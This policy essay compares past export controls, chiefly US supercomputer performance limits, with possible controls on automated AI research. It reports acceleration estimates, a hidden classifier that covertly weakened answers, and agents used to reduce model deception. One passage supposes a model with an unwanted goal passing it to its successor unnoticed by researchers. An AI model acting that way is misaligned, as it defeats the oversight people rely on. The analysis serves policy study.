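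Limited military usefulness and an old taboo can explain why governments banned chemical weapons, but they can't easily explain why chemical companies let inspectors into their factories. Both explanations apply almost equally well to biological weapons, which the Geneva Protocol also covers and which the United States considered of little military use, yet the biological weapons treaty has no inspectors. Differences in the technology and in the industry's attitude are more likely explanations. A microbe can multiply from a trace, so weighing a stock of it reveals little, and biotechnology companies fought inspection.

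Timing may also explain some of the difference. Negotiators finished the chemical treaty in 1992, just after the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow were unusually willing to admit inspectors. The biological talks collapsed in 2001, after a new American administration rejected the draft. With only two treaties to compare, nobody can say how much of the chemical inspectors' access came from the schedules and how much from the timing.

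## How fast the controlled technology spreads

A tonne of phosgene is as dangerous today as it was when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect, so a threshold in tonnes doesn't go out of date by itself. A speed threshold for computers does, because engineers keep making ordinary machines faster. A rule written for the rarest computers in the world may cover office computers ten years later.

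How slowly a technology must spread for a control to work depends on how quickly governments can agree on a rule and revise it. A rule that takes two years to adopt can be useful for eighteen years if outsiders would need twenty to master the controlled step, but for only one year if they would need three.

American export limits on high-performance computers are a well-documented case of technology advancing faster than the rules. The United States restricted these machines because they help engineers design nuclear weapons, aircraft and submarines, and help intelligence agencies break codes. In 1984 it agreed with Japan, the other main manufacturer, to coordinate sales to third countries. The two governments then had to keep revising how powerful a computer must be to need control.

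### Nine limits in fourteen years

Until 2006, officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), one of the rules that set the limits, exporters calculated how fast each processor could do arithmetic, adjusted the result for the length of the numbers it handled, and combined the results if the machine had several processors. The rating was theoretical because it described what the hardware could do at full speed, while real programs spend much of their time waiting for data.

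*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a study for Congress, traces most of the changes. From 1996 the rules sorted countries into four tiers by risk. Western Europe and Japan, in Tier 1, needed no licence, while Tier 4 countries such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. The main disputes concerned Tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

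| Rule or announcement | Limit above which exports needed a licence | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Supercomputers, most destinations |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Supercomputers, most destinations |
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS (military buyers), 7,000 (civilian) | Tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 MTOPS (military), 12,300 (civilian) | Tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 MTOPS (military, from August), 20,000 (civilian) | Tier 3 |
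| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Tier 3, all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Tier 3, all buyers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Tier 3, all buyers |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (a new unit) | Tier 3, all buyers |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that the performance limit for exporting computers without a licence rose nearly a thousandfold between 1993 and 2002. GAO, now the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress. Its figure compares slightly different rules, because it starts from 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), which was the general definition of a supercomputer in 1992. In 1994, exports to China needed a licence above 260 MTOPS, and the rise from that level is about 730-fold. McLoughlin and Fergusson put most new desktop computers in 2004 at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times the 1992 definition.

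### Faster chips and linked machines

Part of the trouble was that ordinary processors improved quickly. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and manufacturers expected to sell one rated at 6,100 that autumn. They expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early in 2001, and officials set the Tier 3 limit just above that rating, at 28,000. Companies planned to make tens of thousands of these chips and systems a month, far too many for a licensing office to track.

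The other cause was clustering, or linking many ordinary computers to work on one problem. By May 1999 engineers had used readily available parts to build clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the president announced fifteen months later. Exporters needed no licence to sell the parts, since each was well below the limit. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) includes a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, and quotes a nuclear weapons laboratory's warning that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

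Larger machines also explain most of the rise that followed. The 2002 limit of 190,000 MTOPS matched a server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips, each rated at 6,500 MTOPS. Those chips were only slightly faster than the 6,100 MTOPS chip of 2000, but the limit had risen almost sevenfold because officials now expected a widely sold machine to have 32 processors instead of eight.

Official reviewers disagreed about how far all this had made control impossible. A Stanford University study for the Commerce and Defense departments concluded in 1995 that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable. It argued partly that manufacturers lost track of a model's machines after two years on open sale, when the first owners began to replace them. GAO's *Information on the Decision to Revise High Performance Computer Controls* (1998) objects that the study offered no empirical evidence.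 GAO's own inquiries suggested that Tier 3 countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

The 2002 increase also came too early. The White House had told Congress that ten named companies would be making the 32-processor server by early 2002. GAO contacted the companies and found that only one was. Several said there was no software or market for such a powerful machine. Officials had therefore based some of the thousandfold rise on unchecked forecasts from computer companies that wanted fewer restrictions.

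Clusters were also harder to use than their ratings implied. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one because, without a manufacturer's software, people had to schedule hundreds of jobs and move the data by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single high-performance machine. The State Department still argued that clusters had made the controls ineffective. This was probably true for problems that divide easily into separate pieces, but less so for other problems.

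### How long the rules took

Congress made the rules slower to change. A 1997 law required exporters to notify the government before sending Tier 3 countries any computer above a set rating, and gave officials ten days to object. The president could raise that rating, but the change took effect only six months after he justified it to Congress. A level of 12,500 MTOPS came into force on 14 August 2000. Sixteen days later, President Clinton told Congress that the level should rise to 28,000. The Federal Register (2000) gave 26 February 2001 as the effective date. By then he had announced that computers of up to 85,000 MTOPS could go to Tier 3 countries without a licence.

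Inspections fell behind too. The 1997 law also required American officials to visit exported machines and confirm where they were. In January 2002 about 700 of these visits were overdue, and some of the computers still to be visited were no longer advanced enough to need control.

Replacing the unit took longest. In 1995 the Stanford study had called MTOPS a poor basis for export control. The formula was especially unreliable for newer chips, because cheap processors had gained special instructions for sound and video that could double their rating without making them much better at scientific work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) introduced another measure in April 2006. The United States had proposed it to the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement only a year earlier, and they agreed within eight months,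 so most of the decade's delay was domestic.

The new measure, weighted teraflops, counts trillions of high-precision arithmetic operations per second. The exporter multiplies the count by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, and by 0.3 for other processors. The limit was 0.75, so a computer with ordinary processors needed a licence only above 2.5 trillion operations a second, and a vector machine above about 0.83 trillion. Officials wanted to concentrate on the specialised machines that few companies made. They accepted that they could not stop clusters, because China already had some among the world's 500 fastest computers. Under the new limit, 28 of the 29 computers that had recently needed a licence for Tier 3 no longer did, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006).

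### The arithmetic of a fixed limit

These delays matter so much because computing power grows exponentially. Suppose the performance available at a given price doubles every *D* years, and officials set a limit *k* times higher than an ordinary machine. Ordinary machines reach the limit after

*t* = *D* × log<sub>2</sub> *k* years.

If the limit is ten times the performance of ordinary machines, they reach it after 3.32 doublings. If performance doubles every 18 months, *t* is 1.5 × 3.32, or about five years. If it doubles every two years, *t* is about six and a half years.

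Setting the limit at a hundred times the performance of ordinary machines, instead of ten times, only doubles how long it lasts, from five years to ten, and exempts every machine between the two limits. Slow rule-making shortens the useful period. If officials choose a tenfold margin and the rule takes 18 months to come into force, ordinary machines will have doubled in performance by then, leaving a fivefold margin that lasts about three and a half years.

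Clustering further shortens the time ordinary machines take to reach the limit. Suppose an engineer links eight of them and, after losses, gets five times the power of one. The cluster would reach the original tenfold limit after one doubling, in 18 months. The date comes even sooner if programmers find ways to do the same work with less computing, as AI developers have.

The calculation assumes that people know how to use the faster machines and can buy them as soon as they exist. For some technologies, neither is true.

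### Quiet submarines

Submarine quieting spread much more slowly. Propellers, pumps and gears make noise, and a shipyard learns to reduce it by building a boat, measuring it at sea and correcting the next one, which may be years away. Much of this skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn on the job and can't fully write down. Navies keep their measurements secret, and there is no commercial market for quiet submarines, so a rival can't buy one to take apart.

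The Soviet Union had built nuclear submarines since the 1950s, but in the 1980s it still needed the Toshiba and Kongsberg machines to make its quieter propellers. Galeev and Sastry add in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that the suppliers kept updating and adjusting the software at Soviet plants between 1982 and 1984, so the Soviets apparently needed the suppliers' help as well as their machines.

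Knowledge of how to make advanced computers also spread slowly. Galeev and Sastry write that the Soviet Union had little access to what American computer engineers knew, except through the rare engineer who worked there, such as Joel Barr or Alfred Sarant. As late as 1998, GAO reported that experts believed the high-performance computers Russia, China and India had built on their own were limited in capability. The builders of the clusters didn't need that knowledge, because they could buy processors whose manufacturers had already done the difficult work.

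Supercomputers seem to have been copied faster than quiet submarines mainly because anyone could buy the hardest part of a supercomputer on a large civilian market, while the hardest parts of a quiet submarine stayed with a few shipyards and their suppliers. The basic centrifuge spread at a speed between the two, and encryption, being software, spread faster than any of them. But the kind of protection that submarines had can fail. Once a company was willing to sell the Soviet Union machines that could cut quiet propellers, the Soviets no longer had to learn all of the craft themselves.

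The need for know-how also limited the military use of computers. Simulating a nuclear explosion takes secret programs and data from real tests, as well as a fast machine. A 1998 Energy Department study concluded that better computers would help China's nuclear programme most, especially if a ban stopped further testing, because China had test data. India and Pakistan had also become better able to use such computers after their own tests that May. A new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on a personal computer, so export limits on faster machines would hardly affect it.

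### Limits that move

Defenders of performance limits can reply that officials can raise the limits as machines improve. If officials always keep the limit at a tenth of the best machines' performance, foreign buyers will stay about five years behind for as long as the policy lasts. The White House made a similar argument in 2006, when it said the new limit would preserve an American technological lead.

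A moving limit keeps the buyer behind the leader but doesn't cap the computing power the buyer can eventually get. Five years after the leader can do a task that needs a fixed amount of computing, the buyer can do it too. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a 958 MTOPS supercomputer, and by 1996 even military buyers in Tier 3 could get twice that computing power without a licence. In 2001 the Energy Department's nuclear security agency judged that 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's weapon designers, but the limit had already passed that level in 2000, even for military buyers.

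How much this matters depends on the hazard. When two armed forces are competing to process signals or plan operations faster, a steady lead is valuable even though both keep improving. But if the hazard is a weapon that takes a fixed amount of computation to design, a lead only delays it. Defense officials said in 2006 that computers last three to six years, so many exported machines would soon be obsolete. GAO replied that a machine the United States no longer found useful might still have military value to another country.

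Officials raised the American limit to follow the mass market rather than the best machines. The officials who set the 190,000 limit told GAO that they had based it on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on what the computers could do for a foreign military. By then, computers at or below the limit met 98% of the Defense Department's own military computing needs, so the remaining lead mattered for few of them.

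Rapid technological change also makes it hard to do the analysis needed to move a limit responsibly. The 1997 law required the president to assess every potential military use of the newly exempted computers. His August 2000 report covered 22 such uses, although an earlier government-sponsored study had listed 172 on machines up to the new limit. GAO criticised the justifications again in 2002 and 2006. The Defense Department replied in 2006 that a complete analysis was impractical because there were too many applications and the technology was changing too fast.

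## Automated AI research and the case that it lacks these features

The American limits on computer exports became obsolete because people designed faster computers. AI developers now give a growing share of the work of improving AI systems to the systems themselves. If this speeds up progress, a rule about AI could go out of date sooner than the computer limits did.

### The research loop

AI research repeats a cycle. A researcher has an idea, such as giving a model its training data in a different order. Someone writes the code, runs an experiment on a small model (training a large one is expensive), and analyses the results. If the change seems to help, the developer tests it on a larger model. Changes that still help go into the next frontier model, which researchers then use in later rounds.

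AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, now help throughout this cycle, but they contribute least to deciding what to study. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of its agents' output in August. Models are getting better at smaller choices. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, compared the next step its models chose in a research session with the step a person had chosen. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to a summary by gentic.news.

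Agents do far more of the coding. Claude writes over 80% of the code Anthropic adds to its systems, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of this code has become the bottleneck. Agents also monitor experiments and fix the ones that break. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Each active experimenter at OpenAI ran more experiments in August than in any earlier month on record, though the company's computing capacity had also grown.

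In the analysis step, models grade huge numbers of outputs that people would once have had to judge. They can also reproduce published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to get the same results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had almost mastered the test fifteen months later. People still decide which ideas deserve a larger experiment, and these experiments use a lot of compute.

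Speeding up one step helps only as far as that step's share of the work allows, a rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose coding takes half the time in a project and agents make it ten times faster. The project then goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, times faster. Even instant coding would only double its speed.

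### How much of the work AI does

Automation is partial while people still do some of these steps. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), published by the think tank Institute for Progress, calls research fully automated only when AI systems run the entire process. AI systems would then build their own successors without people, which developers call recursive self-improvement. Human work would no longer limit the pace of research, although compute still could.

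Anthropic measures how far its AI research is automated with an index based on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that has also broken AI research down into more than sixty tasks. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where humans play no part. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning that it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

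The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* puts the starting point at 1% in March, so the rise was fast on either account. But Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal records, which outsiders can't check. The index also measures who does the work, and research led by Claude isn't necessarily faster or better.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The intern often needs help. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded.

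Models have done better in at least one test that left room for original ideas. Fist and colleagues describe a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97%, while two researchers with a similar amount of time, five to seven days, improved it by 23%. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it covered only one problem and two people.

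### Whether progress has sped up

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its internal AI development. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 estimated that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that a confidential version gave a central estimate only slightly under two and said the true figure might be higher. One of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

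METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October, studying internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks, or standard tests, had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

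METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. Taken literally, this means AI accounted for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without AI the company would have been progressing at roughly 1.2 times its old rate.

The doubling is best treated as provisional. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

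Outsiders also have to take much of the finding on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

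In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model gave a much higher figure, saying it made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for drawing conclusions from a staff survey with a small sample.

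On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress (filing quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. The statements are compatible because the one to investors is largely a forecast and the earlier one is about a single model. But together they mean that the August finding of less than a doubling no longer describes Anthropic's view.

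Even a real doubling would not prove that the process can sustain itself. Suppose a new generation of models takes twelve months to develop, and each generation speeds up research enough to cut the next one's development time by a fifth. The intervals would be 12 months, 9.6, 7.7 and so on. They would total less than 60 months however many generations there were, so progress would become explosive within five years. But if each generation also needed 25% more research than the last, the two effects would cancel out and every generation would take twelve months.

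No one knows which of these is more accurate. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next year, but it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times. According to McCandlish, METR thinks AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself. The public evidence therefore suggests that AI has partly automated research at one company and sped it up substantially, though this picture could change in the next few months.

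### Why the research might need controlling

Automated AI research fits the definition of an enabling technology because the main concern is the hazards it might lead to. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of AI researchers and policy experts, describes two routes to harm. Faster progress would leave less time to notice and prepare for dangerous capabilities. And as AI does more of the research, people would understand and supervise less of it.

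Suppose experts expect AI to make one kind of biological attack much easier in three years, and a defence takes two years to build. If AI progress doubles in speed, the danger arrives after eighteen months, six months before the defence. Fist and colleagues expect this problem mainly in fields where attackers gain more from AI than defenders do. They also worry that a company might keep its best models for itself and gain too much power.

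Lost supervision is harder to quantify. A model with an unwanted goal might pass it on to the model it was helping to build, and researchers who had stopped reading the code might not notice. Anthropic already restricts its models because of what they might help to build. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that the company must wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to work on future models, except for safety research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the idea, reports that he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Amodei doesn't think today's AI can build its successor alone, but he thinks it may be able to soon.

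Sceptics consider the danger unproven. Some compare AI coding tools to spreadsheets or modern programming languages, which also made people more productive without causing explosive progress. Fist and colleagues, who favour preparing for the risk, concede that the risk is hard to evaluate on existing evidence. In August 2026 Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up in AI progress generally. Fist and colleagues also note that fully automated research might only sustain the current rate of progress, and that skill at problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, might not carry over to messier work.

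METR's findings weaken the comparison with spreadsheets, at least for Anthropic. The newsletter writer Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the speed-up is clear only if one includes models the company hasn't released, which would explain why public benchmarks didn't show it. But faster progress doesn't necessarily make catastrophe likely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

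More evidence may not settle the dispute. Toner and colleagues found that the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so each can fit new data into its own view. Workshop participants still broadly agreed that an extreme acceleration was possible and that governments should prepare for it.

### The argument in five premises

If governments did decide to control automated AI research, the record of earlier controls suggests a simple argument that they would fail:

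1. AI research has no physical chokepoint, because it consists mostly of ideas, software and skill. (Contested)
2. Too many suppliers can provide capable AI systems for a small group to close the market. (Contested)
3. Outsiders can't detect the research or tell it from other computing. (Contested)
4. The AI systems that do the research have high civilian value, so a control would be costly and unpopular. (Well supported)
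5. The capability spreads quickly, so rules come too late. (Contested)

Therefore, the controls that worked on earlier enabling technologies would fail on automated AI research.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a control can't work without these features. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a partial counterexample, since it succeeded even though the chemical industry has very high civilian value. The conclusion could therefore be false even if all the premises are true.

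OpenAI's experience supports the first premise. On 7 August 2026, it restricted work with its most capable model, Astra, because early evidence suggested that the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the chips assigned to one kind of training and experiment with Astra-class models fell by 59%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline. So even inside one company, withholding the best model shifted much of the research to other models. The premise is contested mainly because all of that work still needed AI chips, which are physical objects.

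The number of suppliers depends on how capable a system has to be. Stanford HAI (2026), Stanford University's institute for AI, reports March 2026 ratings based on people's votes between pairs of answers from different models. Anthropic led with 1,503 points, while the Chinese company DeepSeek was sixth with 1,424. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 79-point gap means voters would prefer the leader's answer only about 61% of the time. The small gap suggests a crowded market, but the ratings measure which answers people like, and a model that scores nearly as well may be much worse at running experiments. If only the best systems can speed up research much, there may still be few suppliers.

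Outsiders might miss automated AI research because an agent that fixes a bug in training software does much the same thing as one that fixes a bug in a shop's website. METR needed weeks of access to internal data to estimate the speed-up at a company that had invited it in. METR judged that Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A company or government that wanted to hide such research would disclose even less. However, outsiders can find a large cluster of AI chips, as Daley observed.

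The fifth premise is about time. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The six-month wait that Congress once imposed on changes to the computer limits would use up at least half of that lead. Open-weight models spread a capability further. They trailed the best closed model by 3.3% on the March ratings, up from 0.5% in August 2024. The spread can therefore slow down, and it may slow further if developers keep their strongest models to themselves.

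### The civilian value of the systems

The fourth premise is the easiest to test, because the models that help with AI research are mostly those that companies sell, or closely related models. Investors seem to value these products highly. In November 2026 Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in what could be the largest such offering ever, according to KSL.

Customers' gains so far are less clear. In January Toner and colleagues described the evidence on productivity across the economy as mixed, and cited a study in which AI tools slowed some programmers down. This is some evidence against the larger claims about AI's present value. But an industry can resist controls effectively because of what its customers expect to gain, even if many haven't gained it yet.

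Coding matters most here because it is also the part of AI research that agents do best. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, accounts for 4.5% of all public code changes on GitHub, the main website where programmers share their work. The average user spends 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic's usage data. The share of GitHub projects with some activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. A control that took these tools away would disrupt software development in nearly every industry.

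The claimed benefits for science and health are larger but less certain. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. If the proof holds up, it is a major scientific result. The medical claims are mostly about the future. Fist and colleagues write that more advanced AI could lead to cures for diseases, and OpenAI hopes that automated research will make advanced AI cheap enough for people everywhere. OpenAI adds that the same systems could do safety research, so a control might also delay some of the safety work it was meant to allow time for.

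These figures are enough to accept the premise for AI systems in general, but they don't show how costly a narrower control would be, because nearly all the present value comes from using finished models. Fist and colleagues suggest that if automated research became too dangerous, governments could encourage companies to move chips and staff from the riskiest research to running existing models, building products and improving safety. A rule like this would cost far less than one that took coding agents away from their users, provided that regulators could tell the riskiest research from the other work.

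## Whether automated AI research can be separated from ordinary AI use

A rule limited to the riskiest research would depend on whether a government can restrict automated AI research without also restricting ordinary uses of AI.

Governments could separate automated AI research from ordinary AI use by model, task or place. Separating it by model would work if the systems that are good at this research differ from those people use for other coding, because a government could then withhold the research systems and leave the others on sale. Separating it by task would work if an observer could recognise the research from its content, such as prompts, code or results. This is close to what Vaynman and Volpe call distinguishability. Separating it by place would work if a rule could identify the research by who does it and where.

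Four cases help test whether the two can be separated. A student fine-tunes a small model, which means training the finished model a little further on new examples, so it can answer questions about tax forms. An engineer at a weather service asks a coding agent to speed up a forecasting model that runs on AI chips. A safety researcher has agents run hundreds of training experiments to find out how to make models lie less. An agent at a frontier developer rewrites part of the code that will train the company's next model.

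A sensible rule would cover the agent at the frontier developer but not the student or the weather engineer. Many supporters of a rule would also want to spare the safety researcher, as Amodei's waiting period for new models does.

| Case | Line drawn by model | Line drawn by task | Line drawn by place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student | Loses a good coding model | Does on a tiny scale what developers do on a large one | Outside the rule |
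| Weather engineer | Loses a good coding model | May set off a false alarm | Outside the rule |
| Safety researcher | Loses the research agents | Uses the same methods as other AI researchers | Depends on the employer |
| Agent at a frontier developer | Stops only if the developer gives up the model too | Recognisable in context, though many single steps look ordinary | Covered |

### Models that can code but can't do AI research

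If automated AI research used different models from ordinary work, inspectors would only need to check which models a company runs, not what it does with them. Toner and colleagues leave open whether the systems that can automate AI research will be specialized or generally capable. Some participants in their workshop thought it obvious that a system highly capable at AI research would also do well in many other fields. Others expected that it would first need expensive data from each new field.

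Their disagreement was about distant fields such as biomedicine and manufacturing. Even a model specialized in AI research would have to write code, fix bugs and clean data, which is what ordinary companies want from a coding agent. Current products aren't specialized in this way. In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions, Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Claude Fable 5 for the public. Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks, says the two have the same weights but different safeguards. Withholding those weights because they are useful for AI research would also deny them to the student and the weather engineer.

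A government could instead try to make general models worse at AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), which catalogues 28 mechanisms for supporting a ban on some AI research, describes one way to do this. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has helped to draft an international agreement against building superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Such an agreement might limit code to 5% of the tokens (fragments of text) in a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research.

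Limiting the share of code in the training data only loosely limits the amount. A model's 10 trillion training tokens could still include 500 billion tokens of code, and a developer who wanted more could add other text to keep the share within the limit. A limit that worked would make the model less useful to every programmer. The tests have a different weakness, because they can show that a model can do something but, as Scher acknowledges, can't yet establish the most it could do. Separating the two uses by model therefore looks impractical at present, unless developers start building research systems that are poor at other software work.

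### Anthropic's filter on AI development

Anthropic has tried to separate AI research from ordinary use by task. Its model Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests for particular kinds of content. One classifier checks for work on frontier large language models, the kind behind chatbots. The system card's examples of this work are software for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training over many chips, and AI chip design. Anthropic said this classifier should not affect the vast majority of AI research. The company wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might have weaker safeguards.

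At first, when the filter detected such a request, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weaker answer without telling the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that a backlash began within hours of the release. By the next day, Anthropic had apologised and promised to tell users when the filter passed their request to an older model.

Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the company's reason for hiding the safeguard. The company says that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, while a hidden one can have a narrower target and raise few false alarms. A government would probably have to make its restrictions visible despite these disadvantages, because people can't appeal against a restriction they don't know about.

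The student's fine-tuning should pass the filter, but the weather engineer's work might not. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists "kernel development for certain non-standard chips" among the tasks the filter may block. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, directly on a chip. Weather and language models both need fast multiplication, so an engineer with an unusual chip could lose Fable's help with a harmless project. The filter also checks the files and search results the model reads, so a student who uploaded an article on training systems might set it off with an innocent question.

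Anthropic estimated that its original filter on AI research would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the company's expectation that most of this would come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. By comparison, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model in June, presumably because of the biology safeguard. Anthropic's figures suggest that a narrow filter can leave most users unaffected, but they are the company's own estimates and don't measure how much frontier research the filter misses.

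When the filter stops a request, an older model still answers it. In June that model was Claude Opus 4.8, so users whose requests were stopped lost only the newer model's advantage over it. Opus 4.8 could already do a good deal of AI research by itself, as Anthropic's researchers showed two months later.

### Safety research uses the same methods

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents running on Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, flattery and obeying jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour on one AI chip, and received the model's scores on several benchmarks. It then shared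 the result with the others and started again, repeating the process for up to two days.

According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect score. Six experienced safety researchers proposed methods that closed 20% on average. The comparison favours the agents, because they made more than 150 attempts while the human researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing the results. But what the agents learned also generalised, since for all ten problems their top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen.

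Very little in this procedure is specific to safety. With coding benchmarks in place of the deception benchmarks, the same agents could look for ways to make a model better at coding. Chen and colleagues didn't try this, but they did measure general ability so they could reject methods that damaged it. Some of their safety goals are also commercial goals, since a model that invents fewer facts is a better product. A filter applied to an agent's edits to one training script would have little chance of distinguishing safety research from work to make a model more capable.

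In another experiment, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, its best set of about 2,400 examples had closed 65% of the safety gap. Anthropic's full safety training closed 72% in the released version. Sonnet 5 could not change the training method, so this was far from a model building its successor. But a rule against AI systems training more capable ones would have forbidden the experiment unless it exempted safety research. With that exemption, officials would have had to check whether projects described as safety research really were safety research.

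Some critics think nobody could check this reliably. The online essay *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* calls the border between frontier LLM development and other AI research, including much safety research, "extremely blurry", if it exists at all. Job titles don't settle the question either. *The AI Roles Continuum* (2026) cites Anthropic's statement that its engineers do a lot of research and its researchers do a lot of engineering.

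Chen and colleagues' experiment supports this view for single sessions, but less so for whole projects. Each agent began with instructions that named the misbehaviour to reduce and the benchmarks used to judge the result. An inspector who could read those instructions would learn much more than a filter could detect from one prompt. A dishonest developer could write misleading instructions but would still need a real benchmark to decide which methods to keep, and an inspector could ask to see it.

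### Rare research among ordinary sessions

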